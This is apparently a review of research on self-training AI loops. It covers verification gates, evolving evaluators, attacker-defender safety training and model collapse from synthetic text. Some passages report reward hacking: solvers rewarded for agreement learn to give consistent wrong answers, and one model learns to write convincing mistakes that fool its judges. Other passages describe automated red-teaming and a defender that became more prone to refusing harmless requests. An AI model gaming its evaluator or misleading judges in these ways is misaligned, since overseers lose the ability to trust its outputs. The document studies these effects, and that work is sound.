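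Using Python could make the results harder to interpret because the model had already seen a lot of it, the same value can appear in several forms, and some programs give a different output each time. Pu and colleagues therefore created a twin task in a tiny language with 15 operations on two whole numbers, x and y. For example, ADD(x, MUL(y, y)) gives 10 if x is 1 and y is 3. Every valid expression has exactly one answer. The untrained model scored about 14 percent on the Python task and 53 percent on the twin.

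| Gate | Standard for the proposer | Standard for the solver | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Real output | Real output | 71 percent | 61 percent |
| Strict | Real output | Agreement | 67 percent | 63 percent |
| Strict | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 percent | 60 percent |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 percent | 50 percent |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6 percent | 58 percent |
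| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2 percent | 38 percent |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 percent | 18 percent |

With the strict gate, training was stable under every reward that Pu and colleagues tested. The third row is the most surprising, because accuracy on the Python task rose from 14 to 67 percent even though neither role's reward used the real output. Running each program showed only that it had a definite answer, not whether the solver had found it.

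Without the gate, every Python run fell to almost zero, but for two different reasons. Solvers with the agreement reward learned within about 200 steps to agree with themselves almost completely, and were almost never right. If 12 of 16 answers are correct and identical, each of those 12 earns 0.75, but if all 16 are identical and wrong, each earns 1. Because this reward depends only on agreement, a bad program can earn the highest reward instead of earning a low one and dropping out of training.

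Solvers with the real-output reward failed because the pool filled with programs that had no definite output. For example, a program might print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run, which a solver can't learn to predict. On the twin task, which has no such programs, the same solvers stayed near their starting level, at 50 and 58 percent. Solvers with the agreement reward got worse on the twin task too, so Python's quirks did not cause their failure.

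The evidence is strong for the Python task, where the differences are very large, but weaker for the twin. Each twin score comes from 150 questions, so chance alone could easily move it by four points. The gains of 7 to 10 points with the gate are therefore modest evidence on their own, though all three runs show a gain. Pu and colleagues report a single result for each configuration and did not test an eighth combination, the strict gate with a claimed-output proposer and a real-output solver.

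### Why a proposer with access to the truth can do harm

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used real outputs than if it used claimed ones, even though giving the proposer access to the truth might seem a sensible precaution. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox.

Their explanation is that a reward based on real outputs leads the proposer to write clean, well-formed programs. These make it easier for the solver's 16 answers to agree, which the agreement reward encourages whether or not the answers are right. Better tasks therefore led the solver sooner to consistent answers rather than correct ones. With the gate on, the same two rewards led to 67 percent accuracy.

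The effect may be specific to the Python task. On the twin, the run with the real-output proposer ended at 38 percent and the run with the claimed-output proposer ended at 18 percent. Pu and colleagues also did not test their explanation separately, for example by giving both solvers equally clean programs.

### What happens as the gate loosens

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected programs into the pool, using the claimed-output proposer and the agreement reward. When the gate admitted none of these programs, late accuracy on the Python task was 67.4 percent. Admitting 5 percent of them barely changed this, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Late accuracy was still 65.1 percent when 20 percent were admitted, but it was only 0.4 percent when 40 percent were admitted.

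An average that included other coding tests would not have shown this collapse. When the gate admitted 40 percent of the rejected programs, that average was 32.9 percent, slightly above its starting level, and it fell below that level only when the gate admitted 70 percent. The earliest sign of trouble was the gap between reward and true accuracy, which a developer can measure only with some correct answers from outside the loop.

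Theory predicts that a model can still learn from a fixed set of tasks as long as the gate rejects some invalid programs and admits all valid ones. Learning is more fragile in a loop, because the invalid programs that the gate admits also influence what the proposer writes next.

Loosening the gate later did not help either. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 percent of the rejected programs. This run did about as well as the strict version until step 400, but by step 500 it was at 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the strict version. Oddly, the run that had admitted 5 percent from the start did much better, so results may vary considerably between runs.

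A strict gate prevents collapse, but the solver can still stop improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's programs entered the pool. With both rewards based on real outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by practising on stored programs until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside the loop rather than loosening the gate.

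### When another round has nothing left to teach

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a way to detect when a loop has run out of new material. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's text. Their measure, learnable information gain, is

C = L(new) − L(old)

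where L is the average cost of predicting a token, which is higher for less expected text. If the small model captures the old round perfectly, this equals

C = D + H(new) − H(old)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra error from predicting the new round with expectations from the old one. H is entropy, which measures how varied each round is.

In a simplified example, three quarters of the questions in one round are algebra and one quarter are geometry, and C depends only on how predictable the topics are. If the next round has the same mix, C is 0. If the proportions are reversed, C is 0.79 bits, even though the two rounds are equally varied. If the next round is all algebra, C is −0.40 bits, because the questions have become easier to predict.

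Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 percent by round 15. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4 to 55.6 percent, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half. The model was losing ways to solve problems, not just making more careless mistakes. Four common warning signs, including the variety of wording and the variation in rewards, did not signal the decline.

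In tests of six self-training methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training once the gain had stayed that low for two rounds raised the methods' average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, less than a percentage point below the result of choosing the best round in hindsight. Wang and colleagues also use the measure during training to give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers, but the stopping rule helped Qwen3-4B more than the weighting did.

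The measure compares each round only with the previous one, so a proposer that alternated between mostly algebra and mostly geometry would score 0.79 bits every time while repeating itself. Nonsense would also score well because it is hard to predict. A high gain therefore doesn't show that the model is learning anything useful, although a low gain is still a good reason to stop.

Outside material can still help a loop that has stalled. When Wang and colleagues added external problems that resembled the model's failures, its average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 55.7 percent. Huang and colleagues found that self-made questions and human labels can complement each other. Qwen3-4B scored 49.0 percent after training on labelled problems alone, and up to 51.3 percent when R-Zero preceded the same training.

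### How far these results extend

Nearly all these experiments used models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, which are small by the standards of 2026. In R-Zero, larger models improved for longer, but in Li, He and colleagues' comparison even the 8-billion-weight model had declined by the fifth round. Extrapolating to much larger models would be guesswork. Li, Du and colleagues wanted to test MM-Zero on a model with about 38 billion weights but lacked the computing resources.

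Most of the models also come from one family, Qwen. R-Zero's gain was smaller outside that family, with OctoThinker-3B, a Llama derivative, improving by only 2.7 points. Some of the early gains may reflect knowledge the model already had. Dineen and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training can strengthen what a model learned earlier even when the rewards are meaningless. That could explain why the gains came so quickly, and why Qwen3-4B kept its gains for a while with only half its labels correct.

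Mathematics and code suit this method unusually well because their answers are short and easy to compare. Majority voting works poorly for essays or legal arguments, since ten good answers may all be different. Huang and colleagues accept that R-Zero does not yet extend to such open-ended tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the loop to systems that answer questions by searching for information, where many answers can still be checked against facts. *J-Zero* trains a judge for tasks that have no checkable answer, but the judge can itself make mistakes. The strict gate in Pu and colleagues' experiments ran each program twice, and there is no equally simple way to test whether an essay question has a definite answer.

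## What happens when the evaluator evolves with the system it judges?

Systems seem to keep improving for longer when their evaluator improves too. So far, though, tests or human labels have confirmed only small gains, and the largest gains depend on the judgments of other AI models.

An evaluator is whatever supplies the score a system learns from, such as a set of tests or a language model that reads the work. A fixed evaluator stops helping once the system has learned everything the scores can distinguish. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, researcher Alex Iacob says a self-improving AI agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". The system may also learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. A changing evaluator can stay challenging, as the evolving test lists for sorting networks did, but it may drift away from what its developers wanted to measure.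 Neither the networks nor the test lists could change the definition of sorting, but there is no such fixed definition of a good scientific paper.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics by rewarding answers that the model itself approved, and kept the correct answers hidden for checking. The share of answers that the model approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were right stayed at about 20 percent. The model had learned to make more convincing mistakes, which also fooled a copy of the judge from before the training. Even when judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55 percent of the wrong ones. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not inflate.

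Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so it can overstate by up to 80 points when the model is right 20 percent of the time. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it was right far more often, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 to 12 points.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

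Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to keep an evaluator demanding without letting it drift. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change helps. Their system uses tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds the code and prompts that direct a language model to do a task and to evaluate such work. The language model's weights stay fixed, while a meta-agent, also a language model, edits copies of the workspaces and the system tests the results.

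The search is divided into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents that do the task, so their scores are comparable.
2. The search also produces challengers to that evaluator. It scores them on a fixed set of held-out cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the evaluator if it scores higher on those cases.
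4. The search then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the work itself, which the new evaluator scores again only if the search returns to it.

Without erasure, a writer with a 90% acceptance rate from a lenient reviewer would outrank one with a 60% rate from a strict reviewer. When Iacob and colleagues left erasure out, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the archive's ranking, so the new evaluator had little influence.

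A challenger's score is a conservative estimate of its accuracy. If an evaluator has judged S cases correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. A reviewer that is right on 8 of 10 papers scores about 0.53, while one that is right on 75 of 100 scores about 0.67. A challenger therefore can't easily win through a few lucky verdicts.

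The search usually tests evaluators on only some of the held-out cases, so it can still choose wrongly. If Q is an evaluator's accuracy on all of them and every estimate is within η of Q, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Suppose η is 0.03. The search might estimate an evaluator's accuracy at 0.77 when it is really 0.80, and a challenger's at 0.78 when it is really 0.75. The challenger would replace the evaluator, and accuracy would fall by 0.05. A single replacement could lower accuracy by at most 0.06, because each of the two estimates can be wrong by 0.03. With new errors each time, small losses could add up over several replacements. If the search tested every evaluator on every case, η would be zero and each replacement would be a real improvement on those cases.

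### Results on code

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search whose evaluators stay frozen. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, both searches evolved a coder, and the Red Queen version also evolved a code reviewer. The Red Queen coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1 percent), and HGM-H's coder solved 21 (75.0 percent). Tests decided whether a solution worked, so this result doesn't depend on an AI judge, but the sample is small and the difference is only two tasks.

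Each system also had only one run, and the winning coder took more search to find, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out. The extra search probably doesn't fully explain the win, since HGM-H continued much longer without finding a better coder. Single runs are common in this field. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving. Only 22 percent of the studies repeated the whole process at least twice and independently measured the results.

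The code reviewer's verdicts probably did little to produce the better coder. Each reviewer that took over before the winning coder appeared had scored higher than its predecessor on patches with known test results. But during the search, every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80 percent of the patches that failed their tests. The last reviewer accepted only 21 percent of failing patches, but also only 35 percent of passing ones, and it took over after the winning coder had appeared. The coder and reviewer shared much of their code, and 83 percent of the accepted code changes affected both roles, which may explain more of the gain.

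In another experiment, language models wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. One search scored the reward functions only on walking, while the other gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's way. Iacob and colleagues then tested the resulting systems on jumping, which neither search had used. Over five runs per method, the average jump height was 0.365 metres after the search with obstacles and 0.306 metres after the walking-only search. This shows the value of changing a test, but because the tasks followed a preset schedule, it doesn't show whether letting an evaluator evolve would help.

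### Results on papers and proofs

The table compares the main results and shows what measured them. Polyglot is another coding benchmark.

| Result | Evolving evaluator | Fixed evaluator | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE tasks solved | 82.1 percent | 75.0 percent | Tests |
| Polyglot tasks solved | 71.7 percent | 69.9 percent | Tests |
| Accuracy of the paper reviewer | 84 percent | 88 percent | Human decisions |
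| Accuracy of the proof grader | 67.3 percent | 65.7 percent | Human grades |
| Generated papers accepted | 38.8 percent | 21.8 percent | Four AI reviewers |
| Average proof score, out of 7 | 4.33 | 3.73 | Three AI graders |

The paper-writing systems show the largest gain, but no human reviewer read their papers. One of the four AI reviewers had itself evolved in the Red Queen search. Without its verdicts, the acceptance rate is 42.0 percent for the Red Queen writer and 25.7 percent for the other writer, so most of the gain remains. But all four reviewers ran on the same language model and may miss the same flaws. Chen and colleagues warn that new test cases don't solve this problem if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the search. Acceptance rates also varied greatly by reviewer, and the strictest accepted 2 percent of the Red Queen writer's papers and 1 percent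 of the other writer's.

The proof results are less favourable than they look in the table. The graders' scores come from a separate experiment with 548 human-graded proofs, and each is uncertain by about ten points either way. Finding the best proof writer also took about four times as much search as finding HGM-H's. A Red Queen writer found with less search scored 3.73, the same as the baseline. Without the grader that evolved alongside it, the best writer averaged 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a system people had designed for such problems.

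### Correcting leniency towards AI writing

The reviewer from HGM-H accepted 45 percent of the human-written papers in the test, but 64 percent of the papers from one AI writer and 86 percent of those from another. To correct this leniency, the Red Queen search collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded the next challengers for rejecting them. A challenger's target became

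½a + ¼b + ¼r

where a is its accuracy on human papers that deserved acceptance, b its accuracy on those that deserved rejection, and r the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. Suppose one reviewer has a = b = 0.8 and rejects 20 percent of the AI papers. It scores 0.65. A stricter reviewer with a = 0.7, b = 0.9 and r = 0.8 scores 0.775, although both are right on 80 percent of the human papers if half of them deserved acceptance. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5, so the human papers discourage blanket rejection.

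The reviewer the search selected accepted 32 percent of human papers and 29 to 31 percent of AI papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 percent, down from 84. It had become too strict on human papers as well, since human reviewers had accepted half of them. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody checked. The search rewarded challengers for rejecting the collected papers regardless of their quality.

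### Training a judge without labels

*J-Zero* trains its Judge without any labelled cases. The Judge starts as an existing reward model, a network that scores answers, and learns from pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from the Solver's work on smaller subtasks should beat its answer in a single attempt. The Judge's own scores don't decide which answer counts as better, so it doesn't directly train on its own mistakes. Its loss on each pair is

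L = −ln[1/(1 + e^(−d))]

where d is the score of the supposedly better answer minus the score of the other. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes its score up.

With a four-billion-parameter Solver, J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero, which has no Judge, peaked after two. A version of J-Zero with a frozen Judge kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off.

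| System | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero therefore had most of its lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks even without Judge training. On open-ended tasks, training the Judge accounted for about half of the lead, but AI judges score those benchmarks.

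The rule for ordering the pairs was sometimes wrong. An outside language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the Solver's answer above the Challenger's in 88 percent of first-round pairs, but in about 66 percent in later rounds. It rated the answer built from subtasks higher in 21 percent of first-round pairs and in 70 to 80 percent in later rounds. The rule never changes, but its accuracy depends on how good the Solver and Challenger currently are, so it is not a fixed standard.

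*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses labels in a more limited way. Its solver and grader take turns revising their instructions without reference answers, and it uses labelled cases only to pick the best versions and decide when to stop. Both improved on four benchmarks, and a version that did not use labels for selection or stopping performed about as well. Drift is therefore not inevitable, at least when the model's weights stay fixed and each revision is small.

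### Training an attacker and a defender together

In safety training, the opponent can evolve while the judge stays fixed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds. A fixed safety classifier rewards the defender for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Harmless requests are included because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything.

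Liu and colleagues analyse a simpler game in which a refusal scores 0 and a harmful response scores below 0. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, no request can produce a negative score. If one could, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But training may never reach an equilibrium, since learners in zero-sum games can keep circling it. The guarantee also covers only harm that the scorer detects.

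Joint training cut a 14-billion-weight model's harmful responses on one set of adversarial requests from 16.9 to 8.0 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for a defender trained alone on a fixed set of attacks. It also kept the attacks varied. No tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of attacks under joint training, while an attacker that faced a fixed defender used a single tactic 86 percent of the time. The gains also appeared when other judges scored the responses, so the models had not just learned to satisfy one classifier. But the strongest automated attack method still succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, became less helpful after joint training, answering 93.6 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.4.

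OpenAI has used joint training on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against many defenders, because attackers that faced only one often settled on a narrow set of tactics. In a smaller experiment, they tested attackers from different stages of training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against almost all of these defenders, which is evidence of progress rather than cycling. Defenders trained this way also became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against fixed attackers. OpenAI then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6, which resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition.

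### What an anchor protects

An anchor keeps an evaluator accurate on cases like those in the anchor. For example, a paper reviewer that began to accept everything would do badly on the human-written papers in its anchor, and a challenger would replace it. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that several recent systems with changing evaluators still check each new evaluator against an outside benchmark, a formal verifier or human judgment.

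The protection does not extend to work unlike the labelled cases. In the paper-writing experiment, all the human labels are for human-written papers, so the reviewer's accuracy on AI-written papers is unknown. It could fall as the writer learns to produce papers less like the labelled ones. The labels can also be wrong. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to its own standard. Repeated selection on the same labels can also favour evaluators that happen to suit those cases, so the final comparison needs labels that the search has never used.

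Zhou also found that, on questions with a definite answer, a judge accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. When it was merely told to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9 percent. A judge that reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This method can't be used to review scientific papers, which have no single correct version to match.

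## What happens when models learn from text that models wrote?

When models learn from text that earlier models wrote, rare words and phrases tend to disappear, but the models do not necessarily keep getting worse. The outcome depends mainly on whether human text stays in the training set and on how people or programs select the generated text. The models affect each other only through a shared body of text, the corpus, which each model learns from and adds to. They do not compete or set each other tasks.

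### The 2024 collapse experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that should follow each block. This produced a dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated the process for later models. Each new model started from pretrained weights.

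Researchers measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Training on real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity on real articles rose again. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly. By the ninth generation, a model given a passage about medieval church towers continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

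Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less.

Some of the damage may have come from generating the text with beam search, which kept the five most likely partial texts at each step and so favoured common phrasing. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to test whether repeated phrases caused the damage, but perplexity then doubled.

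### Replacing data or accumulating it

In that experiment, each generation's text replaced most or all of the original. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model wrote a dataset of the same size. Error on held-out stories rose round after round when the new dataset replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when it was added to all the earlier data.

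Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a third version with equally large datasets that contained only the latest model's text. Error still rose in that version, though more slowly.

They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round adds T examples, the relationship has d unknown numbers and the noise has variance σ², the expected error after n rounds is

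replacing: E = c × n

accumulating: E = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where c = σ²d/(T − d − 1). With accumulation, the examples from round i make up only 1/i of the training set at that point. Their noise therefore shifts the result by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. For the third version, the terms are 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of c.

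| Rounds | Replacing | Only new text, in growing amounts | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

By round 100, the original data make up only 1 percent of the accumulated training set, yet they still hold the error down.

Models can still lose features of the data when the error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the later models still produced both men and women but apparently no longer produced glasses or other accessories. The language result also comes from TinyStories, an unusually simple corpus written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were machine-made.

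### What "model collapse" can mean

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

- Error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit.
- The output changes shape. Variety shrinks towards zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or the model produces things that the real data would never contain.
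- Additional training data reduce error at a different rate than before.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because error had stopped increasing. In the 2024 language experiment, perplexity also rose at first, then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. Shumailov and colleagues counted this as collapse partly because later models wrote things that the first model never would have.

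Developers don't delete the internet after training each model, so Schaeffer and colleagues expect real data to stay in the training set. They expect no runaway error as long as real data remain there. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't predict how much. They also estimate that people could train trillions of models before approaching total collapse, in which only one possible output remains. That estimate doesn't cover the loss of rare material, which can happen within a single generation.

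### How rare words vanish by chance

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calculates how quickly this happens. The theory uses n-gram models, which predict the next word from the previous n − 1 words by counting what followed those words in the corpus. In each generation, a model learns from the corpus, writes a batch of M words, and the new text replaces a fraction α of the old. If a word has frequency μ and appears K times in the batch, its next frequency is

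μ_new = (1 − α)μ + αK/M

On average K is Mμ, so the word's expected frequency stays at μ. Nothing favours or penalises it. But K varies by chance, with variance Mμ(1 − μ), so the new frequency has variance

α²μ(1 − μ)/M

With full replacement (α = 1), this is the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift, in which a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance alone. If M is 120,000, the frequency of a word that makes up 1 percent of the corpus typically shifts by about 3 percent of its value per generation. The frequency of a word that makes up 0.001 percent typically shifts by about 90 percent of its value, so it can easily drop to zero.

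The chance that a batch leaves out a word of frequency p entirely is (1 − p)^M. For the rarer word this is

(1 − 0.00001)^120,000 ≈ e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30

A word that appears 1.2 times per batch on average has a 30 percent chance of being absent from a given batch. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about six in a million. If the new batch replaces all the older text, a missing word is permanently lost, because these models never produce a word that wasn't in their training text. If the batch replaces only some of the older text, the word can survive in what remains.

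The variance formula assumes that the retained old text has exactly the same word frequencies as before. Riis also analyses a corpus of M words in which randomly chosen words stay, and the variance is then about α(2 − α)μ(1 − μ)/M. Replacing half the corpus instead of all of it cuts the variance to a quarter under the first formula, but only to three quarters under the second.

In this second version, replacing less text delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. A word that fills k of the M positions eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, whatever α is. For a word that appears 12 times in 120,000, that is 99.99 percent. In the remaining 0.01 percent of cases, it eventually fills every position.

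Riis ran the process for 12 generations on the works of three authors, with models that predicted each word from the previous two. The table shows what percentage of the original distinct words and three-word sequences survived.

| Author | Words, 25% replaced each time | Words, all replaced | Sequences, 25% replaced each time | Sequences, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conan Doyle | 86.0 | 47.3 | 71.7 | 21.1 |
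| Austen | 84.7 | 44.9 | 66.1 | 16.9 |
| Darwin | 82.5 | 40.8 | 65.6 | 16.5 |

Three-word sequences are lost more easily than single words because all three words have to survive and appear together again. When a pair of words is missing from the model's training text, the model predicts the next word from the last word alone, so its prose becomes more generic. Drift can also be useful. When Riis added rare misspellings to Austen's text, drift removed many of them, along with some of Austen's own rare words.

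### When selection preserves deeper structure

People and programs also choose what to publish. Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, which reproduces what the corpus already contains, from normative publication, which applies a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty. The difference matters for patterns longer than a model's memory.

Take the repeating sequence 00110011… The pairs 00, 01, 11 and 10 are equally common, so a model that sees only one previous symbol learns that 0 and 1 are always equally likely. It writes random digits, in which each of the eight possible triples has a frequency of 1/8. The original contains only four triples (001, 011, 110 and 100), each with a frequency of 1/4. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original from this random text is

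4 × ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛) = 1 bit per triple

Riis calls a corpus shallow if this divergence is zero, which means a short-memory model could have produced the corpus. Under descriptive publication, only shallow corpora are fixed points. Short-memory writers keep adding random digits, and nobody removes them, so the 0011 pattern fades until looking further ahead no longer helps anyone predict the text. A publisher that accepts only text in that pattern can preserve it, even if many writers have short memories. Similarly, a mathematics journal that checks proofs preserves connections between steps that are pages apart.

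Riis proves that the divergence stays above zero when the normative rules require such longer patterns and favour better text gradually instead of applying a strict cut-off. The divergence is at most L log₂ s bits, where s is the number of symbols and L is how many symbols the published blocks extend beyond the short model's range. The 0011 pattern reaches this limit, which is 1 bit because L = 1 and s = 2.

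Riis compared the two kinds of publication in a matched experiment with an alphabet of five symbols, three-symbol models and blocks of five symbols. In both runs, the models supplied 20 percent of the new corpus in every generation. In the descriptive run, the other 80 percent repeated the current corpus, and the run became stable and shallow, with a divergence below 0.00001 bits after 40 generations. In the normative run, the other 80 percent came from a fixed target, and the run became stable without becoming shallow. Its divergence settled at 2.57 bits, about 55 percent of the maximum of 4.64.

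The experiment illustrates the theory but hardly tests it. The target was a random set of five-symbol blocks rather than correct or high-quality text. The publication rule supplied this target again in every generation, so the deeper structure was bound to survive. Both runs also began with sequences from a three-symbol model, so the descriptive run probably started with little deeper structure that it could lose.

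Filtering a model's output preserves only the qualities the filter selects for. In another run on Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter favoured words that kept the model within familiar three-word sequences. The model could then write for longer without falling back on a shorter context, but its text became more repetitive. Even a filter for correctness can discard useful text if it removes failed attempts, because someone learning to debug programs or search for proofs can learn from the mistakes.

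### From n-grams to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are far more complex than n-gram models, but they learn from the same kind of corpus. Riis shows that any model trained to predict the next token moves towards the probabilities in its corpus, as far as its design and training allow. If a fact or phrase has vanished from the corpus, a transformer trained only on that corpus can't learn it either.

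The n-gram theory can't show how fast transformers lose material or whether the loss is permanent. A transformer assigns at least a small probability to sequences it has never seen and can combine learned patterns in new ways, so a lost phrase may return. The theory also leaves out developers' data curation and training with rewards. Riis does not claim that transformers follow the n-gram equations.

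Experiments with transformers can also give a misleading impression of how quickly models lose diversity. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight models with one to four billion weights on their own text. In every generation, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on them. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98 to 15 percent in three generations. When the only change to the experiment was a new random seed for each generation, the share fell only to 95 percent.

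A seed determines the random numbers a program uses to pick words. The software had used the same numbers for every text in a batch, so it happened to pick the same words in many of them. Training made those words more likely, and the software then picked them again using the same numbers. Seven of the eight models quickly lost variety this way, but all seven kept it when each text had its own seed.

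With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but their phrases remained varied, so measuring variety alone would not have revealed the problem. Liu and Han also found signs of shared random numbers in the published data of an earlier collapse study with a 27-billion-weight model. Some reports of rapid collapse may therefore be partly due to a software setting.

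### What filtering can and can't add

Filtering generated text can slow the decline and also change what the model learns. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that retrain only on examples a verifier accepts. They prove for linear regression that the model moves towards the verifier's best estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. Apart from random noise, the model's distance from that estimate after k rounds is at most ρ^k times the original distance, where ρ is below 1.

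Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. The model starts at 8, and each round halves its distance from the verifier's estimate.

| Round | Model's value | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse as it approaches 11. A stricter verifier only makes it approach 11 faster. A developer who saw only the first two rounds might wrongly expect the improvement to continue.

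In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues first trained an image model on only 500 real examples. The model then trained for 40 rounds on its own images, using only the tenth that a verifier rated most realistic. Its best score on a standard measure of image error was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images deteriorated badly. But the verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 real images, so its filtering passed on information from real data. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, image quality plateaued early or even declined.

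Yi and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with reference summaries and retrained the model on them. The model improved and then levelled off. When they retrained it on unfiltered summaries instead, it stayed near its starting level.

### Synthetic text in larger training runs

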